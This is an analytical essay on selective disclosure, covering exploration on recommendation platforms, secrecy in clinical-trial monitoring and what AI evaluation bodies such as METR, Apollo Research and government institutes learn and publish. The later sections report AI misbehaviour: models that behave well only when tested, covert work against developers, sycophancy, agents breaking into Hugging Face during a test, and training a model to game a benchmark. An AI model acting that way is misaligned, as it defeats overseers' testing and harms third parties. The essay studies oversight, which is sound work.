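Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms by splitting the videos as well as the users. A group with 5 percent of the users, for example, sees only its own 5 percent of the videos. In one group, the system reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive reactions. Once a video had collected enough positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these slots, and Su and colleagues counted only its performance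 after that.

In the group with reserved slots, 119 percent more videos got over 100 further positive reactions within a week than in the other group, and 58 percent more got over 1,000. Over three months, 48 percent more videos passed 10,000, and 54 percent more passed 10 million. Exploration therefore found future hits as well as minor successes. The gap between the groups kept widening, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group producing more videos that attracted an audience.

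These figures count videos and leave out what viewers gave up. Su and colleagues say only in general terms that recommending less certain content often lowers engagement in the short run. To look for a long-run benefit, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some viewers for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. They infer that a larger stock of discovered videos makes viewers more satisfied. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because hiding videos at random removes old favourites along with recent discoveries. They concede that the benefit may level off as the stock grows.

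In another test, the system ranked each video by a score drawn at random from its plausible range, much as Thompson sampling does. Over six weeks, positive reactions to new videos rose by between 1.2 and 2.6 percent, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Su and colleagues suspect that viewers discovered new interests and like fresh videos. If so, most viewers lost nothing by exploring and did not need to be persuaded.

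*The Price of Isolation* (2026) measured a side effect of splitting the catalogue. On a platform where creators post stories, it shrank the pool of new posts without changing the recommendation system. Brief views of new stories fell by 1.2 percent, but viewers watched 19 percent fewer new stories to the end and turned slightly more to established content. With fewer new posts to choose from, the system presumably finds a worse match for each viewer. An experiment like Google's may therefore make exploration look less attractive than it would be with the whole catalogue.

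Pinterest, where people save images called pins, rejected the split design partly for this reason. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative it uses. One group of users sees only pins that existed when the experiment began. The other also sees newer pins but loses an equal number of pins at random, which keeps the two catalogues the same size. The difference in use between the groups measures the value of new content. In 2025, new content increased shopping sessions by 18.5 percent. In North America, its effect on successful sessions of all kinds was 24 percent larger than in 2024, so a gain of 2 percent, for example, would have become about 2.5 percent. Elsewhere, the effect was 49 percent larger. The number of new pins that collected enough positive reactions within 28 days to leave the exploration stage grew by 41 percent.

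This comparison can't separate the value of exploration from the value of novelty. People shopping for this season's clothes would want new pins even if the platform could easily identify the good ones.

Much of Pinterest's effort also went into correcting its models, which underrated new pins because these had no record of past engagement. This work was not exploration in the strict sense. Suppose the model expects 3 percent of viewers to save a new pin and 4 percent to save an old one, but the true figure for the new pin is 5 percent. The model predicts fewer saves if the new pin is shown, but viewers actually benefit immediately. Gudmundsson and colleagues call correcting such errors debiasing and value it because it reduces the need for exploration that worsens recommendations in the short term.

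For deliberate exploration, the simplest version of their system adds a bonus to each pin's score:

bonus = α / √(1 + β × number of times shown).

α sets the size of the bonus and β how fast it shrinks. If β is 0.01, the bonus halves after 300 showings. In one part of the site, this bonus raised engagement with little-known pins by about 3 percent, while improvements to the information the ranking model uses raised it by 18.5 percent. In search, the bonus also depends on relevance, so an untested pin can't rise to the top of results it has little to do with. Gudmundsson and colleagues say that every change they launched had to stay within a strict limit on lost engagement. Such a limit protects users on average, though some may still lose a good deal.

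Choosing better explorers can lower the cost further. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to the exploration system of a large short-video service. It withholds a new video from a viewer if

her predicted chance of being satisfied < the video's estimated satisfaction rate − 2 standard deviations.

With a neutral prior, the cut-off is about 31 percent for a video that satisfied six of its first ten viewers. If the video has satisfied 60 of 100, the estimate is more certain and the cut-off rises to about 50 percent. The filter is therefore lenient when there is little data on a video and becomes stricter as data accumulate on who likes it. The filter reduced exploratory showings by 20 percent, yet the stock of videos the system could recommend grew by 10 percent and viewers were more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

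### Whether platforms manage beliefs

The engineers of these systems check whether people keep watching, saving and coming back. They don't check the theory's central condition, which is that a user who knew the system's rule would still follow its recommendations. An exploratory video appears as the next item in a feed, and the viewer can skip it after a few seconds. If she sees 100 videos a day and five are tests that waste five seconds each, she loses 25 seconds. Few people would study the platform's rule to avoid that. Exploration in these feeds appears to work because the test videos are shown by default and users lose little by seeing them. But the experiments did not vary what users knew, so they can't rule out that users' beliefs also matter.

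Beliefs probably matter more when a bad recommendation does more harm or is easier to recognize. A wrong turn may delay a driver by ten minutes. Che and Hörner discuss search engines, where new pages stay near the bottom because nobody has visited them, and a proposal to move some of them up at random. They argue that this must stay rare, or searchers will stop trusting high rankings. Their example of a platform that went too far is LinkedIn, which paid $13 million to settle a class action over repeated invitations it sent to people in members' address books. The case also involved members' consent, so it is only weak evidence for a theory about credibility.

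A platform could test the theory by telling some users how often it explores and watching whether they still follow its advice. Clinical trials nearly meet the theory's conditions, because patients learn before they enrol that their treatment will be chosen at random and that the organizers will keep the results confidential for a time.

### Who sees a trial's results while it runs

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who review a trial's results as they accumulate. An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health formally proposed such committees in 1967. It reasoned that somebody had to watch for harm, but that the people running a trial could not judge early results objectively.

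The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) sets out how the American drug regulator wants these committees to work. The sponsor, usually a drug company, appoints the committee but should have no influence over it. An independent statistician prepares the comparison between treatments, and the committee discusses it in a closed session. The sponsor, doctors and patients don't see it. The FDA treats results as unblinded even if they are labelled only "A" and "B", since anyone who sees a gap can start guessing which is the new drug. In an open session, the committee and the sponsor discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data.

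After a meeting, the committee's report to the sponsor may be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." This is pooling, because the sponsor gets the same sentence whether the new drug is slightly ahead, slightly behind or level, and learns only that the results have not crossed a threshold for stopping the trial.

The FDA favours secrecy mainly because knowledge of early results can bias a trial. Doctors who believe that the new drug is winning might enrol different patients or judge their symptoms differently, and patients in the control group might leave. Early results are also unreliable, and checking them often raises the risk of a false positive. If a drug has no effect, one test at the usual 5 percent level will wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. With five evenly spaced tests and a rule to stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to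 about 14 percent. The committee can bring it back to 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence at each test, in this case a significance level of about 1.6 percent.

The committee can recommend stopping for three reasons:

- Harm. The FDA usually accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit.
- Benefit. The evidence must be compelling and meet criteria fixed before the trial.
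- Futility. The trial is very unlikely to show that the drug works, so continuing would expose patients to it for nothing.

It can also recommend smaller changes, such as a lower dose, and the sponsor makes the final decision.

Releasing interim results can bring a trial to an early end, as happened with the LIGHT trial, which tested whether a weight-loss drug was safe for the heart. With a quarter of the planned data in, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 41 percent lower in the drug group. The manufacturer made this result public in 2015 while the trial was still running. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12 percent, which could easily have been chance. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it because of the release, and the company agreed. Enrolment was already complete, but follow-up was cut short, and the trial never established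 whether the drug was safe for the heart.

The FDA's 2024 guidance is a draft meant to replace a 2006 version, and neither is binding. The draft is not final or in effect, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an undated page by Advarra, a company that provides services to trials. American regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

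### Persuading patients to take part

A monitoring committee withholds results to protect the trial's accuracy. In *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, Li and Slivkins (2022) propose using withheld results to recruit patients as well. A patient may refuse to join because she would rather choose the treatment that looks best than be assigned one at random. Li and Slivkins propose collecting some results in a short warm-up stage, keeping them secret, and using them in the main stage to make patients more likely to get the treatment that is doing better. Because patients can't see the warm-up results, they can benefit from them only by joining.

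Suppose the old drug cures 60 percent of patients. The new drug is equally likely to cure 80 percent or 30 percent, an average of 55 percent, and is available only in the trial. An even split would cure an average of 57.5 percent of participants, so a patient who cares only about her own cure stays out and takes the old drug. If the warm-up stage reveals which drug is better, giving everyone in the trial that drug would cure an average of 70 percent. But this would provide no further information, because there would be no comparison group. The trial can instead randomize some patients evenly between the two drugs and give the rest the one that did better in the warm-up, with the mix chosen so that participants can expect exactly the 60 percent chance of a cure they would have outside.

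The table shows how this depends on the chance that the warm-up picks the right drug. The last column gives the increase in patients needed to compare the drugs as precisely as an even split would, assuming outcomes vary equally under both drugs.

| Chance that the warm-up picks the right drug | Share of patients assigned evenly at random | Resulting split between the drugs | Extra patients needed |
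|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60:40 | 4% |
| 80% | 67% | 67:33 | 13% |
| 70% | 50% | 75:25 | 33% |
| 60% | 0% | 100:0 | No comparison possible |

The odds stay the same throughout the main stage, so the comparison remains valid even if later patients are sicker than earlier ones. If the odds changed along the way, that difference would distort the results. The statistician corrects for the uneven split by weighting patients on the rarer treatment more heavily. With a 75:25 split, each of these patients counts three times as much as a patient on the more common treatment. Li and Slivkins prove that no other design that patients would willingly join can guarantee errors smaller by more than a constant factor.

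The two main assumptions behind selective disclosure suit clinical trials better than websites. Organizers normally keep early results secret already, and regulators usually require them to fix the design in advance and explain it to patients. The warm-up is harder to arrange. Organizers could pay volunteers for it or use the methods for inducing exploration, but many treatments take months to show results, and most trials treat many patients at once.

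The organizers would also need patients to understand why a trial with tilted odds is worth joining. In the experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, a quarter of subjects rejected a recommendation that was clearly in their interest, and a trial's rule is harder to explain than the one in that experiment. Mansour and colleagues called their earlier suggestion of this kind "highly idealized", which still seems right.

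### Did publishing results end child liver transplants in Israel?

Secrecy also has a drawback, since patients may want results to choose a hospital. In a footnote, however, Kremer and colleagues give what they call a striking example of the damage that publication can do. A court ordered the Israeli government to reveal the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. Although the evidence was far from statistically significant, they write, parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations in Israel "virtually stopped".

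The footnote names no court, date or source, and no readily available court record or press report seems to confirm the story, so it is best treated as an unconfirmed illustration. If the operations did stop, they resumed. According to Israel National News' *Schneider Children's Medical Center in Petah Tikva*, that hospital is the only one in the country that performs liver transplants on children. *Marathon of Liver Transplants* (2021), from the hospital's friends' association, reports three transplants in one week and ten since the start of that year.

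The illustration is plausible because results from so few patients vary a lot by chance. If 90 percent of children survive the operation at a good hospital, an equally good hospital still has a 26 percent chance of losing two or more of its next ten patients. Parents who see eight survivors out of ten may go elsewhere, and then no new results arrive to correct the impression. The group in the running example gets stuck in this way.

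But the parents may have been right. Large foreign hospitals perform more of these operations, and parents who already suspected that those hospitals did better needed little more evidence. The footnote is an argument against publication only if the Israeli hospitals were as good, or would have become as good with practice, and it contains no evidence of either. Publication also puts pressure on hospitals to improve. Kremer and colleagues mention this argument in the wider debate about report cards for doctors, along with the reply that doctors may protect their scores by avoiding very sick patients.

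### Deception, consent and unequal burdens

In the theory, selective disclosure doesn't deceive an agent who knows the disclosure rule, because she draws correct conclusions from every message, as the judge does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. She doesn't know whether she is exploring, but she knows how likely it is. A patient in a clinical trial is in roughly this position, since she has read that her treatment will be assigned at random and has agreed to wait for the results.

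Most platform users have not agreed to anything so specific. A driver who doesn't know that Waze sometimes uses suggested routes as tests will assume hers is the fastest one the app knows. If it is a test, she has a false belief that Waze could easily have corrected. The theory's defence doesn't cover this case, and her belief is false even though the stakes are small. Telling users that some routes are tests would meet the objection without revealing which ones.

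The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. The Act does not require platforms to label individual recommendations as tests, so it appears compatible with selective disclosure. But stating in the terms and conditions that the platform promotes new content would tell users far less than the theory assumes they know. They would also need some idea of how often the platform does this and how much worse off it leaves them.

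Patients who consent to a trial agree not to be told which treatment is slightly ahead, but they don't give up the right to hear about newly discovered dangers. The FDA says that if a monitoring committee finds a new risk, the committee may recommend changing the consent form and, in some cases, asking current participants to consent again.

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) asks whether a system can explore while looking after each user's interests as a trustee would. The system may never recommend an option that it knows to be worse on average than what the user would get by acting alone. This is much stricter than incentive compatibility, which depends on what the user knows. The threshold policy, for instance, breaks this rule when it sends the second agent to option 2 even though option 1 has paid 0.75, nearly twice what she can expect from option 2.

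Bahar and colleagues prove that a system can obey this constraint, give users reason to follow its recommendations, and still be asymptotically optimal, meaning that with enough users it does about as well as the constraint allows. In the running example, though, the system could test option 2 only if option 1 had yielded 0.4 or less, so it would explore no more than under full transparency. Whether the protection is worth the lost exploration depends on the stakes. A doctor's patients can reasonably demand it, while someone choosing a film might happily do without it.

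Medical ethics has a version of this standard called equipoise, which allows doctors to assign treatments at random as long as experts are uncertain which is better. A trial becomes harder to defend on these grounds halfway through, when the committee may think that one treatment is probably better but does not yet have enough evidence to stop the trial. The usual reply is that early leads often disappear, as in the LIGHT trial, and that a patient outside the trial would not know about the lead either.

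That reply is stronger when the new drug is ahead. A participant then has some chance of getting the better treatment, and at worst she gets the standard one she would have had anyway. If the new drug is behind, joining leaves her worse off, and the trustee's rule would forbid enrolling her. This is a good reason for the FDA to accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit.

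Li and Slivkins's design is hard to reconcile with equipoise, which is real uncertainty about which drug is better. The design attracts patients only if the warm-up results are informative, but if they are too informative, there is no longer a good justification for giving anyone the losing drug. In the top row of the table, the organizers know which drug is better and still give the worse one to 40 percent of patients. A warm-up that is right 70 percent of the time leaves more doubt, but the trial then needs a third more patients.

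Even a fair rule can burden some people more than others. If one route in 20 is a test that adds ten minutes, commuters who use the app 200 times a year will get about ten tests each, with most getting between four and sixteen. They all lose a similar amount of time and benefit from one another's tests. A tourist who opens the app once may lose ten minutes and never benefit. In trials, the patients who take the risks often don't benefit either, since a person with a serious illness may not live to use the results.

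Hörner's suggestion of subsidizing people who get bad recommendations would help here, and a navigation service could probably afford it. The service would also have to tell them, at least afterwards, that they had been part of a test.

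## What holders of AI developers' test results disclose and withhold

A few organizations now see test results from several competing AI developers, which makes them evaluation intermediaries. A drug trial's monitoring committee, by contrast, sees the results of only one trial. The AI tests measure, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people who train it. Governments run some intermediaries, and others are nonprofits or industry groups. Most see only what developers agree to share, so the developers have a large say in what anyone else learns.

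### What governments receive

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models that companies make available to it. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI (2025) describes its agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. The UK institute says its work with developers on safeguards is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help the developers make their systems more secure.

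The institute tells the public less. When it released its first results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, as Tech.eu reported in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Readers could learn what leading models could do and how well their safeguards worked, but not which company had made which model. This anonymity spared any developer whose safeguards failed from embarrassment, and left its customers without a warning. The institute also publishes a report on general trends, which the UK government says is meant to improve public understanding and guide its work with developers.

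Governments also share some information with each other. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that the UK AI Security Institute had begun joint testing with the American institute. In May 2026 the UK institute agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June it announced a collaboration with Germany.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements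 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do when it refuses to answer. Experts from other parts of the government may take part, and some tests can be run in classified settings. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and lead to voluntary product improvements. It does not say whether a developer learns anything from tests of its rivals' models.

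The European Commission's AI Office has powers that the British and American institutes lack. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulated attack, and to report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documentation of this work and any other information it needs to check compliance. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse or give misleading answers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so other developers may not see the information the Commission obtains.

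American states have also begun to legislate. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to summarize for a state agency how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An Illinois measure, SB 315, addresses audits.

### What METR sees and what it may say

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted pilot risk report to review, along with an unredacted draft of the company's internal review and sample test data (METR 2025). METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see. It later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR again saw the unredacted report, and also judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable (METR 2026).

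This arrangement lets an outsider check a claim even when some of the evidence for it is unpublished. In one such review, in May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence in the report inadequate, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

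For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also from May 2026, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and review unpublished evidence about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the company. (An agent here is an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, not the person who chooses in the economists' models.) According to METR's thread, which backlist reposted as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which unpublished evidence could appear in the public one.

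The result looks a little like selective disclosure, because METR knows more about the four companies than any of them knows about the other three, and everyone else sees an edited version. But each company decides what to leave out, for its own reasons.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. They may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI, and this information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessors' own work product and the terms of the contract.

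Suppose an assessor with such a contract discovers that an unreleased OpenAI model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Read literally, the contract would bar the assessor from warning Google, or even from using the discovery to design a better test for Google's model. One of the excerpts, however, lets researchers publish what they learn from the publicly released version, and ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI development, so the release date probably matters more than the two-year limit.

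OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It offers to pay all its assessors, although some decline, and says no payment depends on the results. Under these policies, it can still refuse to approve a publication.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

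In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise. Later that month the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord that encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

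The companies and evaluators spent the autumn negotiating those terms. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic later became more open. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work inside the company.

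Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic plans to give other evaluators less access. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier will get more information and be able to publish without approval.

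OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares these arrangements with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
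| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, a research lab | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
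| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | OpenAI | Training runs, to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI gives up its veto over publication but still controls much of the evidence. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026). It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but Apollo can still publish the conclusion and explain how the redaction weakens the case for it.

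A separate rule, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. This gives OpenAI some reason to confirm awkward facts, since readers may assume the worst when it refuses. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

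Several researchers say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

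Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Colleagues who believe them will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

An evaluator given more access may not learn more. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team of six that stays for months should do better, but it will have far more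 records than it can read.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another concern. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has an incentive to please a client. The nonprofits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own funds. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should be able to afford this.

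By the end of November 2026, METR had agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is therefore unusually well placed to notice when the two rivals have the same problem, or when one has already run a test the other needs. The published terms mostly cover what METR may tell the public, and it is unclear how much METR could tell one company about the other.

### What passes between rivals

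The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, is the main organized channel between developers. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Its members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes an agreement that covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into a developer's systems; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act on its own. This last category is the closest to test results. *FMF Information Sharing*, a page that lists updates up to May 2026, still gives the same categories.

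Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. This includes improving evaluations, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, if Google reports a new way around its safeguards, Anthropic can add it to its own tests. Members have exchanged collections of such methods, and the Forum has used the agreement to produce datasets for evaluations. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026).

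The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no details that an outsider could check. The public also can't tell how much each member contributes. A company that only received information would avoid the work of finding weaknesses and the risk of admitting its own.

Some of the sharing also serves commercial interests. Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (April 2026) that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors who train cheaper models on their models' outputs. This is partly a security matter because copying can remove safeguards, but the companies also lose revenue to the copies.

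In the summer of 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an intermediary. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some external safeguards relaxed to make the tests possible. They published the results that August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while the OpenAI models answered more and made more mistakes.

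Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model from both companies except o3 tended, to some degree, to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Each company learned how its models did on tests it had not designed, which is useful because a developer's own tests may miss the same problems as its training. But the models were already public, so neither company had to reveal plans for a future product, and either could have run many of the same tests as an ordinary customer. The exercise shows that rivals can cooperate when little is secret, but cooperation would be harder if they had to exchange results on unreleased models.

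Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says they want to model it on FINRA, the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

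### Security, commercial secrecy and incentives

Security is the most defensible reason for withholding results. A report that explains how to get a model to help with a weapon would help people who want to misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants to share some resources only with selected organizations, and the British institute restricts results that bear on national security.

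Each intermediary that holds unpublished results gives attackers another target. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to METR's accounts for public models, and later searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Claims of commercial secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic lists the computing power it uses and details of its training as examples of commercially sensitive information. A competitor could learn from these, but an evaluator might also need them because they affect what a model can do. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. METR's right to challenge redactions publicly partly remedies this, since readers can learn that the reason for a redaction is disputed, though they still can't see the evidence.

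Another reason the UK AI Safety Institute keeps its methods confidential is to prevent anyone from manipulating the results, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Suppose a model refuses 60 of the institute's 100 dangerous requests. A developer that knew these requests could train the model to refuse all 100. The model would then get a perfect score even if it still answered 40 percent of other dangerous requests.

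The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if the information they contribute can lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore recommends that voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report to the government. This may well lead companies to share warnings they would otherwise keep to themselves, but it also means that a regulator may not hear of a problem that several developers already know about.

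These policies are meant to keep tests reliable and information shared. In the statements cited here, none of these bodies describes a policy of choosing what to disclose to influence which tests developers run. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence may have that effect, but through public pressure, which does not depend on keeping other developers uninformed.

The developers try to influence what evaluators test. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before publication. This delay keeps attackers from using a weakness before it is fixed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that developers state their safety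 claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them in public. Developers would still choose their claims, but readers could see which ones they had avoided making.

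## Whether selective disclosure could induce AI developers to run safety tests

METR and the government institutes now have results from several developers that the other developers can't see, which is what a planner needs. No published paper seems to examine whether they could use this position to get developers to try new tests. A few papers apply the same mathematics to AI safety, but with other parties in these roles.

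*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) treats an AI system as the informed sender and studies how much its human user can still gain if the AI's messages serve its own aims. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes an evaluator who tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy another. The AI can't tell a well-designed test from real use. This is also pooling, but the evaluator hides information from the model rather than from the company that built it.

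Two other papers deal more directly with developers. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies an auditor who checks whether AI companies comply with demands to remove people's data from their models. Keeping the intensity of inspection secret helps the auditor enforce the rule, but announcing it is more cost-effective. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator facing developers who know more than it does about a technology's benefits and harms. The regulator limits how widely developers may use the technology, rather than trying to change their beliefs, and adjusts the limit as it becomes more or less optimistic about safety.

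### A worked case with five developers

No source applies incentivized exploration to AI developers, so this example is an extrapolation, and its numbers are invented. The formula comes from Che and Hörner's example of a film with two audiences. Here, a costly new test method replaces the film, such as one that detects whether a model behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching. Five developers replace the audiences, deciding this year whether to run the method on their current models and next year whether to run it on the next ones.

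A useful method finds dangerous faults that the usual tests miss and is worth 1 to a developer that runs it, while a useless one is worth 0. Running either kind takes staff time and computing power and causes delay, a total loss of 0.4. Everyone thinks a new method has a 30 percent chance of being useful, so developers left to themselves run none. The intermediary's own research confirms a useful method with probability 0.25 and never confirms a useless one.

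Of 1,000 such methods, 300 are useful and the intermediary confirms 75. Among the other 925, 225 are useful. Suppose the intermediary recommends the 75 to everybody and each of the others to any given developer with probability α. A method that this developer hears recommended is then useful with probability

(75 + 225α) / (75 + 925α).

This equals the cost of 0.4 when α is about 0.31. The developer then receives 362 recommendations, of which 145 are for useful methods, and just breaks even by following them all. Without research of its own, the intermediary couldn't make any unwarranted recommendations, because it would have no confirmed methods to mix the others with.

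These recommendations have to stay private, but companies in the same industry forum can easily share them. Suppose the intermediary draws lots separately for each developer. A developer that hears about an unconfirmed method and asks the other four will find, 99 times in 100, that at least one has heard nothing. It then knows the intermediary hasn't confirmed the method, lowers its estimate to 24 percent and doesn't run it.

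The intermediary can avoid this by making one random draw per method and recommending the method to all five developers with probability 0.31. The developers then learn nothing by comparing their recommendations. Che and Hörner note in a footnote that one recommendation to all is as good as separate ones in their two-period example, because they assume that the chance of discovering a good film grows with the share of the audience that watches it. But if one developer's trial is enough to show whether a method works, having all five test it wastes four trials.
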